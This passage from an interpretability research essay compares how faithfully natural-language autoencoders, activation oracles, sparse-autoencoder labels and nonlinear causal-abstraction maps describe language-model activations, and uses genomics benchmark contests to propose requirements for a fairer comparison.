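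The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. NLAs don't receive a question, so they can't base a false answer on one.

Verbalisers may still draw conclusions that the target model hasn't. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of a student writing in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA texts about its own activations than when it read the original document. The activations must have contained relevant information, since they were the verbaliser's only input about the document. But the result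 doesn't show whether Qwen had already reached the conclusion or the verbaliser worked it out from that information.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the danger of too much freedom in a different kind of description, the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. To support such a claim, researchers find a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then change a variable in both and check whether the outputs still agree.

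One of their examples is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second person named is giving. To test whether the network matches the algorithm, researchers run the network on this sentence but replace the part of the activation that the map assigns to the variable. They take the replacement from a sentence in which the first person gives. Making the same change to the algorithm's variable changes its output to "Kristi", and the map passes the test if the network's output also changes to "Kristi". The share of cases in which the two outputs agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

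Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. The definition of a match allows any reversible map, however complex. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without the restriction, any algorithm matches any network under five conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can |
| No lost information | different inputs always produce different activations in every layer |
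| Reachable outputs | every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output |
| Compatible order | the network has room to carry out the algorithm's steps in sequence |
| Correct answers | the network solves the task that the algorithm solves |

The match covers only replacement values that real inputs could produce. The second and third conditions make this match possible. If each input leaves a distinct activation, a complex enough map can recover the whole input and compute the algorithm's variable from it. After that variable is replaced, the map can choose an activation that leads to the required output. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network was computing.

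The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers could find it from limited data, so the authors tried to train such maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about the mango. When the map was complex enough, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, even though they couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the model answers correctly. In the largest model, the most complex map matched almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

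Nonlinear maps also hid a difference between layers that linear maps had found. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers and worse in the third. Nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so they couldn't show where the network held the algorithm's variable in an accessible form.

Even nonlinear maps didn't fit everything. One algorithm for the small network stayed near 50% accuracy, probably because the maps weren't complex enough. More importantly, accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, because the map had learned something about particular names instead of a general rule. In genomics, a full table of k-mers can likewise fit any set of measurements but gives no basis for predicting unmeasured sequences.

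Allowing only linear maps prevents these trivial matches, but it would miss nonlinear representations such as the onion in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear features, and otherwise some explicit trade-off. Researchers had earlier argued about a similar problem with probes, which can also learn a task instead of detecting what the network represents.

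The theorem doesn't apply directly to NLAs or oracles, because they write text instead of matching variables. But their translators are whole language models, so the practical worry is similar. A reader of a short description may not notice how much computation the translator used to produce it.

### The nearest thing to a contest

DREAM5 and IBIS compared models of binding sites on the same proteins and tested them on data they hadn't been trained on. The closest equivalent for these formats is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles help an AI agent predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour.

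In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named max and min. After the researchers renamed them a and b, it made the error in only 1 of 30. The agent had to predict such effects from the original conversation, with or without a tool. True claims were about edits that changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false claims were about edits that changed it by at most 15.

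None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone, for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was similar with agents from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues also tuned the prompts and settings for each tool, including through an overnight search by another AI model, but this didn't help. The tools did influence the agent's answers, but they misled it or missed the relevant information often enough to offset the cases where they helped.

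The NLA texts usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated the causal link between them for only 0.6% of the true claims. English can easily express "the names max and min caused this error", so the format wasn't the obstacle. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do with a different prompt. NLA training also doesn't directly reward causal explanations.

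The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, was already good at reading conversations, so this result doesn't mean that the tools reveal nothing. Given only the original documents, Opus was also much better than Qwen at guessing facts about their authors, which left less for NLA texts to add. A format can therefore reveal something to one reader that another could infer without it.

### Designing a fairer comparison

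The genomics contests suggest five requirements for comparing formats. Studies of language models have met each of them only in part:

| Requirement | Example from genomics | Progress for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit in each format | refitting PWMs before rejecting them | researchers have tuned how agents use some tools |
| Ceiling from repeated measurements | agreement between two arrays | researchers have repeated labels and behaviour, but rarely computed a ceiling |
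| Different kind of data | training on artificial DNA and testing on the genome | researchers have tested single formats, but not all of them together |
| Interventions | changing one base | researchers have compared formats on single prompt edits |
| Cost of the description | counting a model's parameters | researchers have reported label lengths and computing costs separately |

A comparison of the formats' best fits should give each format the same examples, computing budget and chance to improve. It should compare a structured label written from 10 excerpts with an English label written from the same 10, using an explainer with enough practice in both languages. It should also test SAE latents in groups that jointly describe a manifold, since testing them singly would understate what an SAE preserves.

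How accurate predictions can be depends on what researchers want to predict. Running a network twice on the same text gives almost the same activation, so an ideal description could predict it nearly perfectly. Sampled behaviour varies more. With 30 responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues' true and false claims lie at least 35 points apart, so repeating the experiments should rarely make a true claim false or a false claim true. Noisy answers are therefore unlikely to explain why the tools failed to help.

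The descriptions vary too. When Boggust and colleagues used different random samples of a latent's excerpts, the structured method produced the same label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. Identical wording isn't evidence of accuracy, since a method that labeled every latent "text" would be perfectly consistent. A better test would be whether repeated descriptions lead to the same predictions.

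A comparison also needs a baseline, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gets by comparing reconstructions with the wrong activations. The 12-token baseline is stricter, because it measures what the original words provide without any interpretation. Researchers could also train an NLA on activations from a network with random weights, using an ordinary trained model as the verbaliser. If the resulting texts still described plans or suspicions, these would have to come from the verbaliser.

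For the test on different text, researchers could fit every format on web pages and compare their predictions on conversations, program code and books. Bazzani and Mossing did part of this by training NLAs on web text and testing them on blogs, old books and student essays, but they didn't compare the NLAs with SAE labels or oracles on the same texts. The test texts should also include near misses, to show whether context markers or longer descriptions help.

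Interventions should also include pairs of changes. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out prompt edits that changed several things at once, because these make it hard to identify a single cause. That suited their purpose, but it means their contest doesn't test whether a richer format captures interactions. Researchers could make each of two edits alone, then both together, and check which descriptions predict the joint result. They would have to choose the scale in advance, because saturation could otherwise look like an interaction, as it can for binding sites.

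A fair comparison should count both the description and the machinery that produces it. At 500 tokens per activation, an NLA would produce five million tokens about a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. An SAE's labels are much shorter, but its dictionary may contain millions of directions. Researchers could plot predictive accuracy against reading length, and separately against the translator's size and the compute it uses. A short text from a very large translator might be quick to read, but much of its content might still come from the translator.
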